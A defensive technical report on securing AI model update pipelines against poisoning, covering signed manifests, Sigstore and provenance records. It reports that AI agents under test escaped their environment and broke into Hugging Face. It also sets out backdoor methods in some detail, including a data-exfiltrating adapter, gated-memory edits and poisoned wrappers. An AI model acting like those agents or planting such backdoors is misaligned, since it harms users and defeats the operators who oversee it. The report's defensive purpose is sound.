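# Securing AI model update pipelines against poisoning

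## Model updates and the ways poison enters them

A model update pipeline consists of the people, machines and checks that move a new version of an AI model from the computers that trained it to the computers that answer users. Operators use it far more often than they launch new models, because they also retrain the current model on fresh examples, attach small add-ons to it, compress it to save money, or edit its standing instructions. Each change can reach all users within hours and gives an attacker a chance to install a model that behaves well in tests but misbehaves when the attacker wants it to. Securing the pipeline against poisoning means removing as many of those chances as possible and limiting the damage an attacker can do through the ones that remain.

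People often confuse whether the server holds the exact bytes the operator approved with whether the approved model is safe. Operators can use cryptography to answer the first question with near certainty, but not the second, because a poisoned file can carry a valid signature.

### From training run to live server

A large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training gradually adjusts until the model predicts text well. The weights can't be used without some smaller files. The tokenizer splits text into the numbered fragments that the model works on. The chat template wraps each user's message in fixed text that marks who is speaking, and it often includes standing instructions. Configuration files give the model's dimensions and the server's settings, and some models come with their own code. An adapter is a small set of extra weights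 that a server adds to the main ones to specialise the model for a task. An update bundle is whichever of these components a single release delivers. Even a bundle that contains only a new adapter or chat template is a model update, since either can change what users get.

From here on, this report uses an imaginary operator as an example to keep the numbers concrete. The operator serves a model with 70 billion parameters and stores each one as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, so the weights take up 140 GB, split into 30 files of a little under 5 GB each. Its 1,000 servers answer ten million requests a day, or about 115 a second. Five named employees hold keys for signing releases, and a release is valid only if at least three of them have signed it, an arrangement called threshold signing.

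Suppose this operator wants its model to write better code. The training team starts from an existing model, such as its own previous version or an open-weight model (one that another company has published for anyone to download). The team trains that model further on new examples and saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights. Engineers then convert the checkpoint into the form that the servers use. They may merge an adapter into the main weights, change the file format, or quantise the model, which means converting its weights to lower-precision numbers so that it is smaller and cheaper to run. Conversion rewrites the files completely, so nobody can confirm by comparing fingerprints that the converted model is the one that came out of training.

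The next step is signing, which uses hashes and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 64 characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but flipping one bit, even in a 5 GB file, gives a hash that looks unrelated. For hash functions still considered secure, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash. A digital signature ties a hash to the holder of a key. Each signer keeps a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over the hash, and anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key made the signature and that the file has not changed since. Stealing the private key is much easier than forging a signature without it, which is practically impossible.

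The operator's signers sign a manifest instead of signing each of the 30 weight files. The manifest lists every file in the bundle with its hash, and gives the version and an expiry date. The signed bundle goes into storage, which may be the operator's own repository or a public hub, and the servers copy it from there. Copying it to all 1,000 servers means moving 140 terabytes, usually through mirrors and caches that hold copies of their own. The bundle arrives in staging, where the operator can check and test it but it cannot yet serve users. Activation is a separate step, with its own authorisation, that lets the staged model answer users. Each server then loads the weights into its processors' memory, applies any adapters to them, and uses the tokenizer and template to process incoming requests. From then on, users' answers depend on the contents of that memory, which can come to differ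 from the files on disk.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "malicious model". The first is a model file that contains ordinary malware. An attacker hides code in the file or its metadata, and loading the file runs that code on the host machine. Malware scanners and standard software security practices are the first line of defence. The second is a poisoned model, in which an attacker has embedded a hidden behaviour in the weights during training. The model does something harmful when a certain phrase appears in its input, and malware scanners have no malicious code to detect.

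Poisoning, in the wider sense, is any corruption of a model through its training data, its weights or the files around them. Its most troublesome result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. A trigger can be a string of nonsense characters, a topic or the name of a software project.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, rank attacks by how hard they are to detect. Sabotage is easy to detect because it makes the model worse at its job, which shows up in routine performance tests. Systematic political bias is also fairly easy to find, since it appears whenever someone asks about politics often enough. A backdoor is harder to find because it lies dormant during evaluation. Harder still would be a secret loyalty, in which the model works for the attacker everywhere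 and needs no trigger, but Banerjee and Aarne judged this to be beyond current models. Dormancy makes backdoors especially important for updates, because operators compare the new model with the old one on inputs they thought of, and the attacker has picked a trigger outside that set.

### Five entry points

Poison can enter at five points between the data and the server. These points differ in the access an attacker needs and in whether checking the delivered files against the signed manifest would reveal the poison.

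| Entry point | What the attacker must be able to do | Who might be able to | Does a check against the signed manifest notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Publish text that the training team will collect, or add examples to a private training set | For public data, anyone; for private data, employees, contractors, and states or AI agents with access inside | No. The poison is in the weights before anyone signs |
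| Finished weights | Alter or swap a checkpoint before signing, or publish the open-weight model that the operator builds on | Insiders, state intruders, upstream publishers, AI agents with write access to training systems | No, unless someone hashed the checkpoint as soon as training ended |
| Signing step | Control enough keys, or get honest signers to sign the wrong manifest | Insiders, states that recruit or hack them, an AI agent in control of the build machine | No. The signature is valid |
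| Storage or transport | Write to the repository, a mirror or a cache | Outsiders with a stolen account, the host's staff, states, AI agents | Yes, if every server checks before loading |
| Conversion or loading | Alter the conversion tool, the loading code or a running server | Maintainers of third-party tools, insiders, anyone who can reach a badly configured server | Only if the change touches a listed file after signing |

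Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main route. It is also the only one of the five that an outsider can use without breaking into anything, because pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, draws on text from the public web. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories. That text later went into the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and gave users a way around its safety training. But an outsider cannot know whether planted text will survive filtering, or have the intended effect if it does.

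Post-training, the later phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant, mostly uses private data, so an attacker usually needs an insider. That access may also let the attacker read the filters and write examples that pass them. Souly, Rando and colleagues point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that companies often gather fine-tuning data from external contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although they add that the feasibility of this is less well studied. Banerjee and Aarne mention that attackers need no insider where a company trains on its users' feedback, because they can coax bad answers out of the model and then give those answers approving ratings. They also cite work in which a language model acting as a filter failed to remove poisoned examples even after the researchers had told it exactly how the attack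 worked.

An attacker can target finished weights by training a poisoned copy of the model elsewhere and substituting it for the real checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne propose signing checkpoints and verifying their provenance at each stage of development, so that the first fingerprint is taken earlier, as soon as training ends. This helps an operator less when it builds on someone else's open-weight model, because the publisher did the training and the operator's own records begin with the download.

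At the signing step, an attacker can steal keys or corrupt what the signers see. If a single key is enough, one successful phishing message lets the attacker approve anything. Requiring three keys out of five means the attacker has to compromise three people. This protection is much weaker if all five signers copy the hash from the same build machine, because whoever controls that machine can get three honest people to approve a poisoned file. Banerjee and Aarne note that executives are also awkward insiders to guard against, because they can often override security controls and can pass off unusual access as a business need.

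Fingerprints are most useful in storage and transport, provided that somebody checks them, but for adapters often nobody does. Red Hat, the enterprise software company, wrote in September 2026 that teams share adapters on public hubs, attach them to code changes and pass them around in cloud storage without vetting or signing them. It contrasted this with container images, the packaged programs that run in data centres, which firms routinely sign. The risk is greater when servers fetch "the latest version" of an adapter at start-up, because any change to the remote copy then goes live without a release.

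Attackers target public hubs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used hub for sharing models and datasets. The published accounts describe stolen data. Help Net Security's *OpenAI* (2026) lists internal datasets and several internal clusters of machines, and ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* adds user credentials and the production database. Help Net Security mentions no altered model file, but that is weaker evidence than an audit showing every hosted file intact. The security company HiddenLayer has catalogued traces that the agents left in the hub's public repositories. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, an independent researcher found that the agents had already hijacked two user accounts by 13 May and used them to send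 oddly formatted files to the hub's servers. An attacker who hijacks an account can replace a model that the account publishes without any further access.

Help Net Security reports that attackers got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, which made the hub's own processing software run code. Tools that open, convert or load files from strangers have bugs, and a bundle can exploit them before anyone has tested the model inside. An attacker can also use a tool to poison the model, for example a quantisation program that tampers with the weights as it compresses them. Models can be altered after loading, too. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, has an optional mode, off by default, that lets a client that can reach the server's interface attach an adapter to the running model and later remove it. Red Hat points out that this changes no existing file and leaves only an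 ordinary success message in the logs. The mode is meant only for local development, according to a comment in vLLM's source code, but Red Hat says that it is not unusual in production, where teams have copied a development configuration without review. Our operator could therefore have a correct signed manifest on all 1,000 servers and still serve poisoned answers.

Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers because they have money, undisclosed software flaws and the means to recruit staff, though they must fear exposure and retaliation. They rate insiders as moderately likely attackers and expect terrorist groups to try crude poisoning of public data. They also list misaligned AI agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend and might, for instance, tamper with the training of their successors. They judged that current models probably lack the capability,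 but the July break-in casts some doubt on that. The agents in that case were seeking the answers to a test and had no apparent interest in anyone's weights, but they obtained the kind of access that tampering would require. A coding agent with permission to change training code or move checkpoints has insider access, so an outsider who can steer it with planted text gains that access too, even if the agent has no bad goals of its own.

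Banerjee and Aarne leave out ordinary criminals because, they argue, the technical effort outweighs the potential profit. That may be right for the most advanced models, which are their subject, but it looks doubtful for other models, given how little the recent experiments cost.

### How little an insertion takes

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested the long-held assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of a model's web training data. If that were true, a model trained on twenty times as much text would need twenty times the poison, and the largest models would be safe because of the size of their training sets. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size they trained models on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words)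 per parameter, or about 12 billion tokens for the smallest size and 260 billion for the largest. For the two smaller sizes they also tried half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) of the continuations. An increase of 50 already means visibly broken text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data.

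The same pattern held for poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. The backdoor made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Poisoning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service produced a similar result. The fine-tuning results are the more worrying ones for an operator who updates often, because updates consist largely of fine-tuning.

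The study's experiments stop at 13 billion parameters, so they do not support some of the broader claims made about them. Anthropic's plain-language account heads the main result with the statement that model size does not matter for poisoning success, and Banerjee and Aarne take the study to suggest that a few samples can poison models of any size. If 250 documents were also enough to poison our operator's 70-billion-parameter model, they would make up about 0.00003% of a training set of matching size, but nobody has shown that they are enough. Gibberish is also a crude and conspicuous payload, chosen because researchers can measure it before the model has had any further training. Most important, Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, and they say they have not shown a complete attack. In a side experiment with a different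 backdoor, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The study found that large datasets do not give the protection people thought they did, but it leaves open how often such poison would reach users.

Poisoning a model is easier for someone who controls the fine-tuning than for someone who can only plant text and hope it ends up in the training data. In July 2026 Digital Trends, relaying a story in The Register, reported an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security firm Semgrep. She first fine-tuned an open-weight model to break a coding convention that she had explicitly told it to follow. She then found that after ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than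 $100, and larger models were easier to corrupt than smaller ones. The article doesn't name the model or give a success rate or test size, so the figure of ten is only a rough indication. It also isn't directly comparable to the figure of 250 documents, because Paxton-Fear chose the training data herself and didn't have to get anything past anyone. An upstream publisher or an insider on the training team would be in the same position.

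Red Hat's article describes the same kind of attacker, with a smaller package. It reproduces a demonstration by the security research group originsec, in which the entire attack sits in a 35 MB adapter for a model with half a billion parameters. The model plays an assistant for drug researchers that can send email. Training the adapter took 270 examples, 140 of which taught normal behavior, and about six minutes on a single consumer graphics card. With the adapter attached, the model answered general questions properly and sent routine emails to colleagues. When a message contained confidential-looking compound data, the model sent that data to an outside address and gave the user an ordinary reply that didn't mention it. The email tool was a dummy that wrote to a local file, and all the data were invented. Because the trigger was a topic, a text filter would have had no fixed phrase to look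 for. A malware scanner would have found nothing to flag either, because the adapter file contained only numbers.

The published comparison covers only four prompts, two harmless and two with confidential data, on a very small model. It shows that the method can work, but not how often. The security company AISLE provides better evidence that the method carries over to other models. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the researcher used an adapter to put a backdoor into each of five open-weight models with different architectures. When the task was to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run, 100% of the models' outputs contained the planted payload. All five models behaved normally on every other task in the test.

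These results are a reason to count criminals among the possible attackers, because six minutes of computing on a gaming graphics card takes little technical effort and a stream of unpublished drug data has an obvious buyer.

How much of a model an attacker has to alter also matters. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examines gated memory, a component that has only recently appeared in large open-weight models. Besides its ordinary weights (the backbone), such a model has a huge table of stored entries, and the last few tokens of the text determine which entries it looks up. A small set of further weights, the fusion parameters, converts each entry into a form the model can use and sets how much of it to add. Leaving aside a smoothing step, the memory adds α × W × e to the model's internal state, where e is the retrieved entry, W is the learned matrix that converts it, and α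 is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the entry fits the context. A trigger phrase always looks up the same entries, so an attacker who alters this component has a built-in way to make the model respond to the trigger.

They first built a toy model of 14 million parameters, small enough to examine in detail. After they altered the fusion parameters and 72 rows of the memory table, the model produced the attacker's chosen output on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger and on 0.1% of otherwise identical inputs without it. Restoring the clean memory entries or forcing the gates shut reduced the rate on inputs with the trigger to 0.32% or less, so the backdoor worked through the memory. The attack still succeeded 90.3% of the time when they altered only the fusion parameters.

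The researchers then altered 0.019% of the parameters in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-parameter model released in August 2026. All 32.8 million altered parameters were fusion parameters. They tested the model on 115 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, with each request wrapped in text meant to defeat refusals. The altered model complied with 47.8% of the requests when the trigger was present and 0.9% when it was absent. Without the trigger, the unaltered model complied with 1.7%, or two requests to the altered model's one, so an evaluator who didn't know the trigger might have judged the poisoned model a slight improvement. On 50 requests from a second test set, AdvBench, a separately trained version complied with 64.0% when the trigger was present and none when it was absent. General knowledge declined slightly, from 87 correct answers on 100 simple questions to 84.

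The success rate of half to two thirds is well below the 100% in AISLE's test, and few models have the component so far. But the experiment is evidence against Banerjee and Aarne's view that direct changes to a model's weights are a low priority because they are easy to detect. This holds for their examples, setting weights to zero and adding random noise, which noticeably reduce performance. A trained, targeted change causes no such drop, whether it is in a memory component or a handful of neurons. The same share of our operator's model would be about 13 million parameters, or 27 MB out of 140 GB.

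Comparing files reveals the alteration at once. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that checks a model's files against a manifest signed by the publisher before anything loads. In their trial, it accepted the original Qwen files and rejected the altered ones. The check has to cover every file that holds any part of the memory. Checking only the backbone and the memory table would have passed the poisoned model, because the attack on Qwen changed neither. Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that the program cannot help if the model was already malicious when the publisher signed it.

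## Listing and hashing every part of an update

A hash check can't detect changes to an unlisted file, so building a manifest starts with listing everything the servers will read.

### Building the manifest

Suppose the example operator's new coding model is a directory of 35 files after conversion. Thirty hold the weights, and the other five are the tokenizer, the chat template, the model configuration, the server settings and an index that records which weight file holds which part of the model. The operator adds a 36th, a release file of a few lines. It lists the model's name, its version number (say, 41), a date after which no server should start using this version, and the versions of the serving software the operator tested it with.

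A program goes through the directory and computes a hash of each file, usually with SHA-256. It writes one line per file, containing the path and the hash. The 36 lines take up about four kilobytes and cover 140 GB of files. The program then puts the list into a canonical form, with a fixed order and layout, so that anyone who hashes the same directory gets exactly the same text. Hashing that text gives a root hash for the whole bundle. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, suggests using the root hash as a short identifier for a model in other documents. Finally, the operator signs the list, which requires three of its five key holders.

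If one byte of the seventeenth weight file changes in storage, a server that hashes its copy finds 35 matches and one mismatch, and it rejects the bundle. An attacker who also updates the hash in the manifest invalidates the signature. The operator can tell from the mismatch which file changed, but not why, because a failing disk and a backdoor would both cause a mismatch.

An added file is easier to miss. An attacker might leave all 36 files unchanged and put a second chat template beside them, under a name that the serving software looks for first. Every listed file still matches its hash, so a checker that only checks the listed files will pass the bundle. The checker also has to list the files in the directory and refuse any that aren't in the manifest.

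The list includes a version number and an expiry date because a signature never expires on its own. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that anything the trusted signer ever signed will pass a signature check. Someone who controls the storage can therefore swap in an older release with a known flaw (a rollback attack) or a different model from the same team. A server can reject both if it checks for the expected name and minimum version. An update that delivers only an adapter must also list the root hash of the model it belongs to, since an adapter trained for version 40 may behave differently on version 41. Fogel and colleagues make the same point about memory tables that publishers distribute separately from the backbone.

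Simpler schemes work badly for models. Signing each file separately lets people mix files from different versions, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains. An attacker could pair the weights of version 41 with the chat template of version 38, and both signatures would be valid. A single hash over all the data prevents that, but editing one line of the server settings means hashing 140 GB again. With a hash per file, several processor cores can share the work, and a machine that needs only some of the files can check only those. For extremely large models, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests hashing portions of files.

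Hashing a large update need not slow its delivery. Kliukovkin tested this with 140 GB of data, which took 37 minutes to download without hashing. Hashing the data as it arrived changed that time by less than 0.1%. Hashing it in a separate pass afterwards made the whole process 53% longer, because the machine had to read everything back from disk. The test machine's slow disk was limited to 125 MiB per second, so the processor could easily keep up. With much faster storage, hashing could become the bottleneck, and doing it on graphics processors could then help.

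### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

An operator can write all this itself or use a shared format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presents one such format, a standard that Google, NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and others developed through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The software that implements it comes from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. Version 1.1.1, from October 2025, was still labelled "alpha".

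The signature is a separate file stored next to the model, so publishers don't have to change any model format. Red Hat describes three layers inside it. The innermost is the list of file paths and hashes. The next is an envelope containing that list and the signature over it. The outermost, called a Sigstore bundle, adds what is needed to verify the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. To verify a model, the tool first checks the signature, then hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the signed list. In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting one configuration file from an IBM model made verification fail.

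The tool can leave some files unchecked, which matters in production. By default, it skips files belonging to Git, the version-control program, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). Sigstore's *Releases* page also lists an option to ignore any file that is present but missing from the manifest. This option is convenient on a developer's laptop, where stray files pile up, but on a server it lets the second chat template through. IBM's *signature verification* page is stricter and tells users to make sure, before verifying, that they have not added, removed or modified any file.

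The format also has no fields for the version, expiry date and compatible software. Maruseac and colleagues mention future support for an optional section of custom annotations, and Sigstore likewise describes signed model-card information as a plan. The operator's release file can hold these details instead, because the tool hashes and signs it like any other file. The server's own software must then read the file and enforce the expiry date, because a standard signature check does not.

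### Keys, certificates and a public log

OpenSSF uses the same hashing scheme and signature format for every kind of key. The simplest is an ordinary key pair, but every server needs the right public key in advance, and a thief who copies the private key can sign releases until every server stops trusting it. With a certificate, an authority vouches that a key belongs to a company, so the servers only need to trust the authority. The tool also accepts keys held in hardware devices, which are much harder to copy and would suit the illustrative operator's five key holders.

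Sigstore's own method, its recommended default, does away with long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the steps. The signer, either a person or an automated training job, logs in with an existing account from a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a fresh key and stays valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public transparency log, where Sigstore can add entries but nobody should be able to remove them. Someone checking the model later specifies the identity and login provider they expect, and the tool confirms that both match and that the log contains the entry. The check still works after the certificate has expired.

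The log makes secret signing harder. Without it, a rogue employee could sign a poisoned release and send it to a single customer, and the company might never learn that the signature existed. If customers accept only signatures that appear in the log, the employee has to leave a public trace. The trace doesn't stop an attack by itself, so someone at the company has to watch the log for signatures the company doesn't recognize. Sigstore was still developing a tool to automate this when it released version 1.1.1. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* notes that a log records who signed a file but not which registry delivered it, so a copy from an unfamiliar site looks the same as one from the official site.

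Identity-based signing moves the risk from stolen keys to stolen accounts, because anyone who takes over the signer's account can get a genuine certificate. It also depends on outside services. Kliukovkin notes that clusters cut off from the internet have to use keys or certificates, and a company may not want a public record of every internal release. Sigstore supports private installations for that case, but a private log offers less protection against insiders who can tamper with it.

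### Who signs, and who checks

*Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) argues that open models have a supply-chain problem and proposes Sigstore as a remedy. The Coalition for Secure AI's paper, which its board approved in September 2025, sets out a wider scheme in which a producer makes signed claims about a model and each consumer decides whose claims to believe. An integrity claim ties a model to a hash. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim might give its score on a test. If a claim turns out to be false, consumers can trust its author less in future, but that does not protect anyone already running the model.

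The paper grades organisations by maturity. At the first level, they sign models as sealed packages. At the second, signatures link each model to the models it came from. At the third, machines read detailed claims and use them to enforce policies. Like Banerjee and Aarne, the paper advises signing as early as possible, and adds that consumers should verify again just before the model loads.

Large publishers have started on the first level. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs Granite models with Sigstore's tool, and HiddenLayer reported in 2025 that Google was working on a prototype. Checking is further behind. In July 2026 Kliukovkin found that servers still had no built-in enforcement and that operators had to set up checks by hand. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on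 for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. The add-on verifies a model's signature against a stated identity, but only for workloads that an administrator has marked. Kliukovkin has proposed putting the check into KServe, a popular model-serving platform, where the download happens. The proposal was still under review in July.

### Why signing the weights is not enough

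A common shortcut is to sign only the weights. One problem is that the signed weights may not be the ones that run. Many people run quantised copies in the GGUF format, often made by someone other than the original publisher. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 to see whether an outsider could rebuild the quantised file exactly from the recorded inputs. None of the 198 repositories that contained a weight file recorded enough information to do so, partly because the format has no field for the compiler and processor settings that affect rounding.

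The files can often still be reproduced. For four repositories that did disclose their other inputs, Liu and Tsai supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part. They then rebuilt seven of eight files byte for byte on ordinary x86 processors. An operator that does its own conversion knows all these settings. It can hash and sign the converted files, and it can run the conversion on two separate machines and compare the results, which would expose tampering on one of them. These checks would not help if the original weights were already poisoned.

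The second problem is the text files around the weights. The attack in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) left the models untouched and changed only the wrapper (the code that builds prompts and formats answers) and a metadata file. The wrapper contained a hidden marker, and the metadata contained two hashes. If the marker and the wrapper's own text both matched the hashes, the wrapper altered the model's answer before the user saw it. Reading either file alone did not reveal this condition. For safety, the alteration was harmless, usually a visible banner. A demonstration app on Hugging Face triggered no security warning.

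Arif and colleagues tested this with fifteen models. On the five in the main comparison, the alteration appeared in 91% to 100% of cases with no defence, and in 75% to 82% when signatures covered the weights and packages but not the wrapper and metadata. The safest reading is that partial signing gave no protection, since a signature check on the weights does nothing to the output. They attribute rates below 100% to how answers were displayed, parsed and filtered, and say that the hidden condition itself never failed.

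Signing the whole bundle stops the attack if the wrapper was clean when it was signed. No experiment is needed to show this, because any later change to the wrapper changes its hash, which then no longer matches the manifest. In the study's main scenario, however, developers copy a tainted example from a public site, so signing everything they copied would include the attack in the signed bundle. The attack as designed also needs a secret key in the victim's running environment, which an outside attacker would often struggle to put there. An attacker who can change the wrapper could instead use a cruder condition that needs no key but is easier to spot.

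Arif and colleagues also propose checking the wrapper each time it runs, using a hash that ignores comments and spacing so that harmless edits don't trigger alerts. Hashing the exact bytes is safer for a release. In Python, indentation determines which lines a condition controls, so two programs that behave differently could have the same hash if spacing is ignored.

An attacker can also hide extra parts in the model's structure. In the programme for a November 2026 conference of OWASP, a software security foundation, Das (2026) describes adding 136 kilobytes of weights between two layers of Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model for security analysts. That is less than 0.001% of the model's size at 16 bits per weight. Das writes that the component acts only on a hidden phrase and that the result passes a byte-for-byte hash comparison. The programme entry mentions a published stress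 test but gives no success rate or test size, so for now the only support for the claim is Das's own account.

The claim about hashes can hold only if the comparison leaves out the new component or uses reference hashes computed after it was inserted. A complete manifest of the clean release would reveal a changed or extra file. The danger is greater when the component is added before the release is signed. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, cites an image-recognition experiment in which researchers wiped all the weights and retrained the model on clean data. The backdoor built into the model's structure still worked 96.2% of the time, while one stored in ordinary weights worked less than 2% of the time. Reviewers therefore need to read the configuration and code that define the model's layers, since retraining may not remove a backdoor built into the structure.

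### Files that run code when opened

Some model files are programs. Python's pickle format, which many older model files use, saves an object as instructions for rebuilding it, and these can call almost any function on the machine. STAR Labs' *Pickling the Mailbox* (2026) traces a maximum-severity flaw in Cisco's email security products to this behaviour. After getting past the login check, an attacker could run commands on the device by sending pickle data in a single web request. A model server that opens a stranger's pickle file runs the same kind of risk. A hash check protects the server only if it happens before the file is opened and the signed version was harmless.

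Scanning for malicious files is a weak substitute for refusing risky formats. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) describes a search of model-sharing sites using YARA, a tool that compares files with known patterns. On Hugging Face, 2,562 repositories, or about 7%, matched at least one pattern. But 83% of the matches were to a pattern for a 3D graphics format, and most of the others indicated virtual machines, not confirmed malware, so an operator relying on these scans would mostly be checking false alarms. The Coalition for Secure AI gives a ban on pickle as an example of a rule a company can set for itself, and the program that builds the manifest is a good place to enforce it. Hubs sometimes offer the same model in several formats, so the operator should also leave the pickle copy out of its bundle.

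The usual replacement is Safetensors, a format that holds a short description of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. A Safetensors file contains no instructions for the loader to run, although a bug in the loader could still cause trouble. Other files in the bundle can still contain code. Some models need their own Python code, and a chat template is a small program in a restricted language. GGUF files store the template with the weights, so a file that people think of as weights can also change how the server builds its prompts.

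A file that holds only numbers can still contain a backdoor, as originsec's poisoned adapter did. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examines attacks that edit a model's main weights after training. The operator can't detach such an edit as they could a malicious adapter. If the operator has a trusted earlier copy of the model, they can compare its weights with the new ones, but retraining changes many weights for legitimate reasons, and a small malicious edit could be hard to pick out among them.

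## Recording where a model came from

The signers of version 41 can confirm that their copy matches the manifest, but they can't tell from the hashes which data or code produced the model. For that they need a provenance statement, a signed record that identifies a file by its hash and lists the data, code, tools and people that produced it. The record is also useful after a release. If the operator discovers in November that an intruder has been adding examples to one of its datasets since March, it can search its provenance statements for every model trained on that dataset.

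### What to record

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list the facts that a training team should record. Their list leaves out the parent model and the person who started the run, and both belong in it. A complete record for version 41 might look like this:

| Item | Entry for version 41 | What someone can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Hash of the checkpoint at the end of training | Whether a given file is the one this record describes |
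| Parent model | Root hash of version 40 | Whether that hash belongs to an approved release |
| Data | Hash of each dataset snapshot, and the rule for sampling from it | Whether the stored data have changed since |
| Code | Exact revision of the training scripts and their configuration | What those scripts do |
| Environment | Hash of the container image, library versions, processor type, drivers | Whether a second machine has the same setup |
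| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, random seeds | Whether a rerun uses the same settings |
| Run | Start and end times, hash of the logs, account that started it | Whether these fit the cluster's other records |

The output hash ties the record to one exact file, whereas anyone with access to the storage can move a name like "version 41" to a different file.

Version 41 also passes through several steps between training and release, and each step needs its own record. If the operator merges an adapter and then quantises the result, the merging record should list the checkpoint's hash as its input, and the quantisation record should list the merged model's hash. If one step's output hash differs from the next step's input hash, somebody changed or swapped the file in between.

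Tan and colleagues propose storing some of the settings and the processor details only as hashes. This keeps trade secrets out of the record, while anyone who already has the settings can confirm that they match. But a hash doesn't show the original value, such as a learning rate, so an operator who may want to repeat the training also has to keep the plain values elsewhere.

Most of the entries are claims that the hashes cannot confirm. The data row shows that a dataset existed in a certain state, but not that the training run used that dataset and nothing else. An insider who adds 250 documents to the run without listing them produces a record in which every hash is correct. How far the record can be trusted therefore depends on who wrote it and how easily they could have lied.

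### in-toto, SLSA and bills of materials

Operators can write these records in a format that other tools can already read. It comes from in-toto, an open-source framework for documenting how people make software. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, which lists files by name and hash, and a predicate, which holds the claim about them. A separate field gives the type of claim, so the same wrapper can carry a training record, a virus scan or a test score. in-toto's *Specifications* page lists 1.0 as the stable version of both the original specification and the newer framework for such statements. The OpenSSF manifest is an in-toto statement whose claim is just the list of hashes.

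A signed in-toto statement proves that the holder of a particular key made a specific claim about a specific file, but not that the claim is true. For example, a developer could sign a statement that a model was trained only on licensed code even if it wasn't.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of industry guidelines for software that addresses how hard the record is to forge. Google (2023) argued that developers of machine-learning models should adopt it together with Sigstore. In November 2025, SLSA (2025) announced version 1.2, which added rules on how developers write, review and manage source code. SLSA's website still listed 1.2 as the specification's version in June 2026.

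SLSA's *Build* page defines levels for the process that turns source code into a finished program. Level 0 requires nothing. At Level 1 a provenance record exists, which helps people avoid mistakes such as releasing from the wrong version of the code, but anyone can forge the record. At Level 2 a hosted build service writes and signs the record, so nobody can alter the program afterwards without invalidating the signature. Attacking the service itself may still be easy, although the risk of being fired or sued will deter some employees. At Level 3 the service also prevents builds from influencing one another and stops user-written build steps from accessing the signing key. Forging the record then requires exploiting a flaw in the service, which most attackers could not do.

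Level 3 is hard to meet if we treat a training run as a build, because researchers often write their own training scripts and log in to running jobs to fix problems. If the script can reach the signing key, anyone who edits the script can sign any record. The example operator should have the cluster's scheduling service write and sign the record, and keep researchers out of that service. It should also make sure they can't intervene in a run without leaving a trace. A release candidate for SLSA's first version required a complete list of a build's outside inputs at Level 3 but accepted a best effort at lower levels.

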